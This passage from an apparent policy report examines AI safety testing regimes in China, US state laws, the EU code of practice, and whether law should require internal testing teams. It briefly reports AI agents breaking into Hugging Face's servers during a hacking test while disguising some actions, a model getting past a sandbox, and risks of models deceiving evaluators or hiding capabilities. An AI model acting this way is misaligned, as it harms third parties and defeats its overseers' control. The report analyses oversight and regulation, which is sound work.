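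Singer saw the pledge as a possible foundation for international agreement, and it shows that Chinese companies were willing to accept the principle of red-teaming. It has had little visible effect on what they publish. Eighteen months later, none of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all signatories, had produced its own safety framework. One expert on the index's panel dismissed such commitments as "generic". But a voluntary pledge that mentions organisational structures is a more direct statement about staffing than many companies have made, and a regulator could build on it.

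### What the Chinese state tests

Chinese rules from 2023 require the provider of a public generative AI service to file its algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment before launch. Other requirements cover labels on AI-generated content, records of training data and the questions a model must refuse. A technical standard sets out the method for the assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has complied with the binding rules.

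A company that breaks these rules risks fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of its service, or removal from app stores. CNA notes that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished writing the rules. No American authority had comparable power over the launch of ChatGPT.

The assessment mostly covers a service's effects on its users and on public information. A model could pass by refusing forbidden questions even if it is very good at breaking into networks. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how companies should assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its main testing requirement covers only hacking.

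CAICT runs a separate set of tests. Its July 2025 results covered the safety of 15 models when used for coding: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", the safest category (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026).

CAICT is evidently willing to rate Chinese models poorly. It also reports that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. But it does not name that model, and most of its published results are anonymous. Customers can't use anonymous results to avoid a dangerous model, and a company whose model does badly faces no public pressure to improve it.

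CAICT's interest in content also affects what it looks for in a model's reasoning. In a joint test with the Chinese company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content risk. An American tester reading the same reasoning would be more likely to look for signs that the model knew it was being tested or planned to deceive someone.

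For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July and receive certificates. Participation is voluntary, so a developer can leave out a model that it expects to do badly. The new programme goes beyond content to test coding models, AI agents and platforms for developing models. However, a certificate for a secure development platform would not show how much a model could help an attacker.

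Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. A government framework first described it in September 2024, and a year later an expanded version warned that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent, then acquire resources and seek power. According to The Indian Express, the latest AI Safety Governance Framework names the risk of models obtaining system permissions without authorisation, deceiving their evaluators, hiding their capabilities or getting round safety controls. Testers at Anthropic and OpenAI look for several of the same dangers.

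However, SemiAnalysis concluded that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, so a company whose model becomes much better at hacking has no new obligation to test it. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, similarly says that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reporting to the government.

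This may change for AI agents. Under a May 2026 policy, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and officials have begun to draft a mandatory national safety standard. For now, the state checks content before launch, CAICT tests models that companies choose to submit, and developers decide whether to test for the most dangerous abilities.

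### Why Chinese developers publish so little

Mistral publishes as little as DeepSeek but isn't subject to Chinese disclosure rules, so some of the causes must be more general than Chinese politics. Five explanations seem plausible, and more than one can be true.

Chinese models may lag behind the frontier, and a developer whose model is far from being able to help make a weapon has less reason to spend months testing for that ability. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model among the 10 most capable, and the institute kept it in the index partly because of its continued investment. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on whether other models are better. Kimi K3 was capable enough to get past the AI Security Institute's sandbox. A company also can't know that its model is below a threshold until somebody has tested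 it. Google DeepMind published its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro even though the model had not reached any of the company's critical levels.

Many Chinese developers release *open weights*, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. This is a reason for more testing before release, because the company cannot take the model back afterwards and users can remove its safeguards. Outsiders can test the model too, and may find problems that the developer's own staff would miss, but they can start only after the release. OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before release by training it further on biology and hacking to estimate the worst that somebody could do with it, and published the results.

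State testing could also replace voluntary reporting. A company that has already passed a security assessment may see little benefit in publishing a second set of results, especially if its customers trust the official ones. This is a good explanation for the lack of voluntary reports on harmful content, but a much weaker one for the lack of reports on biology or loss of control, which the binding assessment does not explicitly cover.

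Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and it restricts how they disclose software vulnerabilities. Z.ai used to keep a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. It later took the list down and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that even companies that want to disclose information need the government's permission. American companies have no comprehensive federal duty to disclose incidents either, but Hugging Face was free to announce the attack on its systems before it knew who was responsible, which a Chinese victim might find harder to do. Secrecy would also be the hardest explanation to confirm, because a company that tests well but is not free to publish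 looks the same from outside as one that does not test.

The fifth possibility is a shortage of experienced people. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, looked at openings at Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. On average, the Chinese companies asked for 1.6 years of experience and American ones for 5.5. Much of the difference comes from jobs that required none, including those aimed at students. Among postings that gave a figure, the average was 3.4 years for the Chinese companies and 5.5 for the American ones.

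A young workforce could be a disadvantage in biology tests but matters less for hacking tests, which a talented graduate may be able to design. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says the company hires for ability rather than experience, so the low requirements may reflect that preference more than a shortage.

Wu and colleagues give no count of safety roles, so their study can't show whether Chinese companies are hiring testers. Even a count would reveal little about a company like DeepSeek, which had only 47 openings in total.

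## What the law requires of developers now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU's AI Act covers the most capable models on the European market. Such laws can require a company to test its models without requiring it to employ testers.

### Five duties

- **To test.** The company must find out whether its models are dangerous, using its own staff or somebody else's. China's assessment of public chatbots before launch is a duty of this kind, though mostly about content.
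- **To publish a policy and follow it.** The company must explain how it deals with dangerous abilities, and then do what it said.
- **To maintain an internal function.** The company must keep people in post whose job is to test its models or oversee the risks.
- **To submit to audits.** The company must let an outsider check whether it has met its obligations.
- **To report incidents and protect staff who speak up.** The company must tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong, and must not punish employees who raise the alarm.

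A developer that dismissed all its testers and paid an outside firm to run the same tests would still meet a duty to test. It would also still follow its own policy, unless the policy promised an in-house team. It could still admit auditors and report incidents, although fewer of its employees would be able to recognise an incident. It would breach only a duty to maintain an internal function, and only if the law required that function to include testers.

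None of the four laws requires a standing, dedicated testing team. The EU comes closest, through a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; policy and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
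| Testing | Whatever the company's policy promises | As in California | As in California | Required |
| Policy | Publish and follow | Publish in detail and follow | Publish and follow | Code: write, follow and send to the EU's AI Office |
| Internal function | Describe "internal governance practices" | As in California | As in California, and an auditor assesses internal controls | Code: assign responsibilities and resources |
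| Audit | None | None | Every year | No yearly audit, but the code calls for outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Code: within 2 to 15 days |
| Staff protection | Yes | None in this act | Yes | Yes, for staff with contracts under EU law |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

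### Which companies the laws cover

The three states use the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had revenue of more than $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer has to publish some basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public, but it does not need a safety framework.

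The state laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

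The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. The AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it, according to METR's comparison of the four laws, updated in July 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to keep the rules focused on the frontier. The code also covers harmful manipulation of people, which the American laws leave out.

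### The wording in the state laws

New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use.

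Nothing on the list requires the company to test a model. In a note on the Illinois law, METR argues that developers have to carry out risk assessments anyway, because they must publish a summary of the results with each new model. But they have to carry out only the assessments that their own frameworks call for, whether that means ten thorough tests or one brief review.

Whether a company needs a testing team depends on the ninth subject, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A testing team could be one of these practices, but a monthly meeting of executives could be one too. The company only has to describe its approach, and the law sets no standard the approach must meet.

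New York's law contains the same phrase. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. A framework that states only that the company takes testing seriously would be harder to defend in New York than in California.

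New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to ask developers how many testers they employ and what those testers do, which outsiders have been unable to find out. The text does not clearly give the office the power to require a company to hire more testers.

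These laws can still oblige a company to keep its existing testers. If its framework says that an in-house team will test every model, the company must comply or risk a fine. It can remove the statement, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. OpenAI's promise to do this for its Frontier Governance Framework therefore matches a legal duty. Leaving an abolished post in the framework could count as a failure to follow the framework.

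### What an Illinois auditor will check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The company must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises.

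The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". This covers how the company appoints and empowers the senior people responsible for carrying out its framework. If the head of testing could not get enough computing power or see the full results, the auditor would have good reason to mention it. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

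This comes closer to requiring an internal function than the other two state laws do, but the Act does not specify how much power the senior people need or require any of their staff to be testers. METR describes the audit as procedural, because the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published its reports, not whether its models are safe. If a framework promised 60 attempts at a dangerous task, the auditor would have to confirm that testers made 60 attempts but, unlike a good internal auditor, would not have to ask whether 60 was enough.

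### How close the EU's code comes

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it does not specify who should do the testing. None of the American laws requires developers to test their models.

The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific. Developers that sign it promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model and run lighter tests at set points throughout its life. They must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

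Three parts of the chapter deal with the people who do this work. Measure 8.1, on responsibility, describes four roles:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, watches over the whole process.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and is responsible for risk assessments.
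- **Assurance:** someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the process is adequate.

This is close to the three lines model, with the board above it. A company that fills all four roles this way normally counts as complying with the measure. The executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that could create the risk, such as research.

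OpenAI, which has signed the code, may not meet that condition. Its safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and through her to the chief research officer. If OpenAI has given either of them the monitoring role, it does not seem to meet the condition. But it may have chosen somebody else, and the code allows companies to allocate the responsibilities differently if they can show that their arrangement is suitable.

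Measure 8.2 requires the company's leaders to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to everyone with a role in managing risk. The amounts must be appropriate for the risks, but the code sets no minimum budget or number of staff.

Appendix 3.4 is about the evaluation teams themselves. They should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger, so a team that tests for biological risks needs someone who understands biology. METR summarises what the company should give them:

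- suitable access to the model, which may include its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards
- information such as the training data and earlier results
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support

The code calls for outside evaluators to have adequate resources too. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the recommended time. This does not prove that Anthropic failed to comply with the code, because METR's review had a narrow purpose and the company may have relied on other evaluators to meet its requirements.

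Measure 7.3 is the closest the code comes to requiring a testing team. It requires a company to tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave to its "internal model evaluation teams". The wording implies that such teams exist, but the measure does not require a company to keep one between releases. A company could bring in qualified people from other departments before each release and send them back afterwards.

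A developer that releases models often would struggle to disband its testing team between releases. Anthropic's two system cards of September 2026 came out three weeks apart. If each model had 20 business days of testing before release, work on the second would have begun before the first came out. In practice, the code therefore requires a company that releases models this quickly to keep a permanent team, while a company that releases one model a year could comply with a temporary one.

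### The legal force of the code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and it states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the AI Act. The main benefit of signing is a clear way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, while Meta declined to sign. The Act still requires Meta to test its models, and Meta must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

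xAI's signature is interesting because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Under the code, xAI should give the AI Office an account of its internal evaluators whenever it releases a model that the code covers. European officials may therefore know more about xAI's testers than the public does. The code could also influence developers outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations.

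Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and a company that earned that much every quarter for a year would face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, the amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in that quarter.

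Large fines do little to deter poor testing if the regulator can't recognise it. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to change its hiring rules, because it has to compete with the companies it supervises for the same specialists.

### Incidents and staff

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have caused any of these.

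The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must show a material increase in catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to bring it out. The category might cover the attack, because the agents disguised some of their actions during a test of hacking, not deception, but lawyers could argue about whether such small disguises were serious enough. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on much broader grounds.

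The European rule is easier to apply. Under the code, a company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI identified its models as the probable attackers on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report. However, the AI Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, which may exclude the research model that did most of the damage. The case for reporting is stronger because the attack also involved a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

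California and Illinois give special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That describes internal testers well, but the laws protect them only if a company employs them. This protection would help the imaginary Anthropic biologist who has no breach of policy to report. She can tell the state's attorney general, without showing that anyone broke a rule, if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

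If the company then punished her and a Californian court found that her disclosure had probably contributed to the decision, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 already requires these internal channels, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as something Illinois added to California's approach. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

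### Whether publicity is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but thinks it would be inadequate as a national standard. It mainly objects that the law sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A large developer could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If the developer discovered such a risk in a model already in use, the law would not require it to reduce the danger. It could also withdraw a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, and nobody would systematically check whether it had kept its earlier promises.

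Supporters of SB 53 see publication as a way to make companies' promises enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that it makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments. Once a promise is public, employees can recognise and report a breach, and the attorney general can seek a fine. A company that weakens its promise must explain why, which gives journalists and customers a chance to object.

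This is a good reply where a company has already promised something specific, as the leading developers have, but not where a company promises little. The threat of fines may also discourage precise promises. A developer that stops at 1,100 attempts at a dangerous task can be fined if it promised 1,200, but has little to fear if it promised only "appropriate testing". SB 53 also doesn't forbid developers from dropping commitments, and it was already in force when Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause in February 2026.

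Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. New York's legislature repealed that version before it took effect and replaced it with one much closer to SB 53, so the objection to SB 53 now applies in New York too. Illinois's audits address the complaint that nobody checks whether companies follow their frameworks, but auditors cannot require a company to strengthen a weak framework.

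The EU's code sets some minimum standards. For the main dangers, a company that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, and it may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The company decides what counts as acceptable, but it has to justify the decision to a regulator.

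### The White House accord and preemption

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These subjects overlap with the EU's code and Illinois's audits, but NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding". Internal controls can take many forms, so a company could sign the accord without promising to keep a testing team.

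State law could give the accord some indirect force. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely claimed to have appointed an independent auditor under the accord, California could argue that it had broken this rule. California could not make that argument against a company that openly ignored the accord.

The state laws face opposition from the Trump administration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order in which Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". His administration's National Policy Framework for AI also called for preemption, meaning federal law would override state law, including state rules on AI development. The firm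 thought California's and New York's laws could be prime targets. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

All three states allow federal rules to replace part of their own. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own.

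## The argument for a legal requirement, premise by premise

Few people have argued in print that the law should require frontier AI developers to have internal safety testing teams. Former employees and directors of AI companies have told lawmakers that internal safety work is too weak, but they mostly asked for outside audits, published test results and protection for whistleblowers. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction that combines their evidence with points from debates about outside testing and internal audit.

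1. Failures of frontier models can harm people outside the company.
2. Testing during development prevents some of that harm.
3. Some of that testing needs access and speed that only insiders have.
4. Left to themselves, companies keep their testing teams too small or too weak, or do not keep them for long enough.
5. A legal requirement would produce working teams, not nominal ones.

Therefore the law should require such teams, unless the costs are too high or something else would do better.

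The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, so strong evidence for four of them can't make up for weak evidence for the fifth.

### Harm outside the company

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. That is enough to establish the first premise as worded. Unlike customers, outsiders like Hugging Face also can't protect themselves by switching to a more careful developer.

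A sceptic could accept this and still think the harm is too small to justify a special law. Nobody has reported any deaths from the break-ins of 2026, which fell far short of the catastrophes that the state laws are meant to prevent. Even Schuett, who wants developers to strengthen their risk governance, acknowledges that some researchers think the risks are overblown, or at least currently low.

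Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, answers a similar objection in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). She writes that AI companies often argue that the science of safety is too young for regulation, yet they keep finding ways to build more capable systems. She also describes the science of measuring AI risks as extremely immature. If she is right, the absence of a disaster is only mildly reassuring.

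Waiting for a disaster is also riskier when a company cannot recall its model because it released the weights or someone stole them. Schuett adds that others often reproduce or improve on a popular model within a year or two, and that they are typically independent researchers who can't afford extensive safety measures.

When a senator asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). She was seriously concerned if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and somewhat less concerned if they were wrong. Two years later, OpenAI released a model whose hacking abilities it rated Critical, which makes the milder concern harder to justify. The first premise is secure, but people still disagree about how much harm to expect, and that affects how much of a burden a legal requirement should be allowed to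 impose.

### Whether testing prevents it

The best support for the second premise is that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests found. But nobody can observe the harm the model would have done if released, and most accounts of tests catching problems like this come from the developers themselves.

Testing also has limits that no team can remove. Schuett points out that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow, and testers cannot feasibly check for all of them. Some are discovered long after release, and users can create new ones by training a model further or connecting it to tools. Tests can also cause harm, as several did in 2026.

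A simple formula helps to weigh these points. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability *p*, testers find it with probability *c*, and the company then acts effectively with probability *a*. If the danger would cause harm *H*, testing prevents an expected harm of

*p* · *c* · *a* · *H*

If the test itself has a probability *q* of causing an accident with harm *h*, testing reduces harm overall only when

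*p* · *c* · *a* · *H* > *q* · *h*

If there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 50% chance that testing finds it and an 80% chance that the company then acts, testing prevents 0.8% of *H* on average. If testing also has a 5% chance of causing an accident, it is still worthwhile as long as the accident would do less than 16% as much harm as the danger itself. These numbers are invented, but tests of whether a model can help with pathogens should meet this condition easily, because written questions about biology are very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Good containment matters most for hacking tests, which are a closer case because the accident and the danger can both be a model breaking into a stranger's network.

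The formula also shows that finding a danger and acting on it are equally important. Excellent testers who find 80% of dangers prevent 32% of the harm if their company acts on only 40% of their findings, which is less than the 40% prevented by ordinary testers who find 50% of dangers at a company that acts on 80% of their findings.

The second premise is only that testing prevents *some* harm, which is very probably true. We can't say how much it prevents, because we don't know the real values of *c* and *a* at any developer.

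### Outsiders with the same access

Emma Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, wants universities and nonprofits to do much more of the testing. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), she proposes a network of independent institutes, with their own computing resources and stable funding, that would test models before and after release. She writes that the public should demand "independent testing that doesn't rely on company assurances alone". If these institutes could see everything a company's own testers see, the third premise might be false.

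*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside testers' current access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often "black-box", meaning they can only send prompts and read the replies. They rarely get source code, training data or internal test results. Even black-box testing is easily disrupted. A provider may update the model partway through an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results, or switch to a weaker version without notice when its computers are overloaded. Some software faults appear only after hours of testing.

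A law could remove many of these obstacles, and there are good reasons to want it to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outsiders who could see a company's internal results, methods and safeguards might expose its blind spots and badly calibrated thresholds. With lasting access to the same version of a model, they could also repeat the company's tests and check whether it had published only its best runs. But much of this work is reviewing results that the company's own staff have produced, so it is more valuable if the company has a capable testing team.

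Access does not let an outside institute respond quickly either. OpenAI's rule that staff must explain a serious alert within 30 minutes works only if somebody on call understands the test and can stop it. An institute could station its own people inside the company for this, and they would then be doing an internal team's job for a different employer. This might be an improvement, because the executive responsible for the launch would not write their performance reviews.

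Outsiders probably could not take over testing soon, judging by Hatheway's own figures. Private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. She is probably right to blame this concentration for the lack of independent scrutiny, but the concentration also means that most of the people who could do the testing already work for developers.

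She also compares AI with medicine, where companies must conduct clinical trials under the regulator's framework. The drug company runs or pays for these trials, and the regulator reviews the results. The comparison therefore supports combining company testing with outside review more than replacing one with the other.

The third premise holds only in a weaker form. Some of the testing requires people who are inside the company continuously, but they need not be its employees. The premise therefore gives no reason for a law to stop a company from asking an outside organisation to provide part of its team, provided those people have the same access as employees and can act as quickly.

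### What companies do without a legal duty

OpenAI and Anthropic built testing teams before any law required them to, which poses a problem for the fourth premise. If the leading developers test voluntarily, a mandate might only add paperwork.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that building a team is easier than keeping it strong. Four people with inside experience of AI companies testified about this at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* hearing on 17 September 2024.

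Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, told the senators that safety work hinders promotion because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". Somebody who prevents an accident can't prove that it would have happened. She said that people who specialise in safety therefore rise more slowly than their peers and are less likely to become leaders who could change the company's norms.

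David Evan Harris described the same problem at Facebook, where he had worked on civic integrity, which includes protecting elections. Early on, an acquaintance told him that the work sounded interesting but that they never joined such teams because they would have nothing to show in a performance review. Harris had also heard of managers asking staff to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies. Both safety teams he had worked on at Facebook and its parent, Meta, no longer existed when he gave this account.

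According to William Saunders, OpenAI often promised customers a release date first and then decided how much safety work to do. Toner writes in her testimony that in some companies launch dates dictate "how much safety work can be crammed in beforehand". She writes that her time as an OpenAI director taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She told the senators that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a board to approve deployments and, citing press reports, that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

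This evidence has clear weaknesses. It is two years old, and all four witnesses had left the companies they were criticising. Toner had been on the board that dismissed Sam Altman, so she isn't a neutral judge of his company. Mitchell and Harris worked mainly on ethics and elections, where results may be harder to show in a performance review than a finding that a model can break into a network.

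But the witnesses came from different companies and described similar pressures, and the promotion problem has a plausible cause that would affect any preventive work. Toner also said that employees at several companies had told her, in effect, "please help us slow down", because they wanted external rules they could point to. If these employees are typical, some of the people a mandate would affect might welcome it.

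Toner told the senators that the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team had already been reassigned, and two later heads have since moved to other work at the company. The team therefore had at least three heads in under three years. A developer that bears only part of the harm from a disaster also has a financial reason to spend too little on preventing it.

The voluntary teams are also concentrated at a few companies. Harris described a metaphor he knew was used at two or more of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear chasing the companies. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company only needs to do better on safety than one other. If executives think like this, the least careful developer sets the standard for the others, and judging by the public evidence of testing at xAI and Mistral, that standard is very low. A mandate would change little at a developer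 that already has a good team, but it could raise the minimum for the rest.

Good evidence therefore supports the fourth premise's claims about weakness and short duration, at least at some companies. The evidence that teams are too small is much poorer, because outsiders don't know how many testers a company has or needs.

None of the four witnesses concluded that the law should require testing teams. Toner recommended transparency, licensed outside auditors, whistleblower protections and clearer liability. Saunders asked for outside testing and independent oversight, and Harris for licensing and liability. Mitchell wanted research funding and more disclosure. They may have doubted that a required team would work better than the ones they had seen.

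### The risk of a team on paper

As a reason for that doubt, Mitchell said that it is helpful for companies to have safety teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but that the teams are usually absent when executives make critical decisions. A company could satisfy a badly written mandate with a team that has no part in those decisions. Schuett similarly worries that staff might comply with a safety framework's commitments only superficially.

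There is no AI law of this kind to study, so the best evidence on the fifth premise comes from other industries. American law has required or relied on in-house safety functions in drug manufacturing, banking and aviation, with quite different results in each industry.

### Drug factories: the power to reject a batch

American drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit. The rule, 21 CFR 211.22, appears in eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* and is short:

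- The unit has "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including those that a contractor makes for the company.
- It can review production records to check that there were no errors, or that somebody fully investigated any that occurred.
- It must have adequate laboratory facilities available.
- It approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.
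- Its responsibilities and procedures must be in writing, and staff must follow them.

The rule specifies what the unit can do and what it needs for that work, so a company can't easily comply merely by giving somebody a title. It sets no minimum number of staff.

An inspection finding published by FDAnews, a trade news service, shows how an inspector can detect that a unit lacks real authority. One manufacturer's written procedures left out the unit's power to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had reviewed and approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream and had also released the batch.

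In American law, a drug counts as adulterated if the company broke the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, so the inspector did not have to show that the cream was dangerous. The government can ask a court to let it seize the product or to stop the company from making more.

This case is good evidence that a law can define an in-house unit precisely enough to be enforced. It is weaker evidence that the unit makes patients safer, because it involves one violation at one company and doesn't compare factories with and without such a unit.

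### Banks: risk committees and chief risk officers

Researchers have made that kind of comparison for banks. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Banks had until 2015 to comply, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

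The main study is *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024). It measured how risk changed after banks that lacked a committee or a risk officer when the law passed came into compliance, and compared this with the change at banks that already had them. For committees, it also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Too few banks were close to the $50 billion line to do the same for risk officers.

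Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. They also looked at extreme losses, the likelihood of default, the use of derivatives and bad loans. They summarise the results of 120 versions of the analysis in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog:

| Apparent effect of the committee or officer | Share of the 120 analyses |
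|---|---|
| Significantly lower risk | 3% |
| Significantly higher risk | 14% |
| No significant effect | 83% |

If the requirement had no effect and the researchers used the common 5% standard for significance, chance would produce a significant reduction in about 2.5% of the analyses. The 3% they found is therefore not evidence that the requirement worked. The increases are more frequent than expected by chance, but many of the analyses use the same banks, so the increases are not 17 separate pieces of evidence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that the mandate had no significant causal effect on risk, though Drexel LeBow, one researcher's business school, mentions weak evidence that risk officers increased it.

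There are several possible explanations. Banks may have treated the requirement as a nuisance, or appointed people who were not qualified to catch serious problems. Some may have felt safer with a committee in place and deliberately taken more risk. The banks without a committee in 2010 may also have been simpler businesses with little use for one. In that case, the study is less relevant to companies with complicated risks, such as frontier developers.

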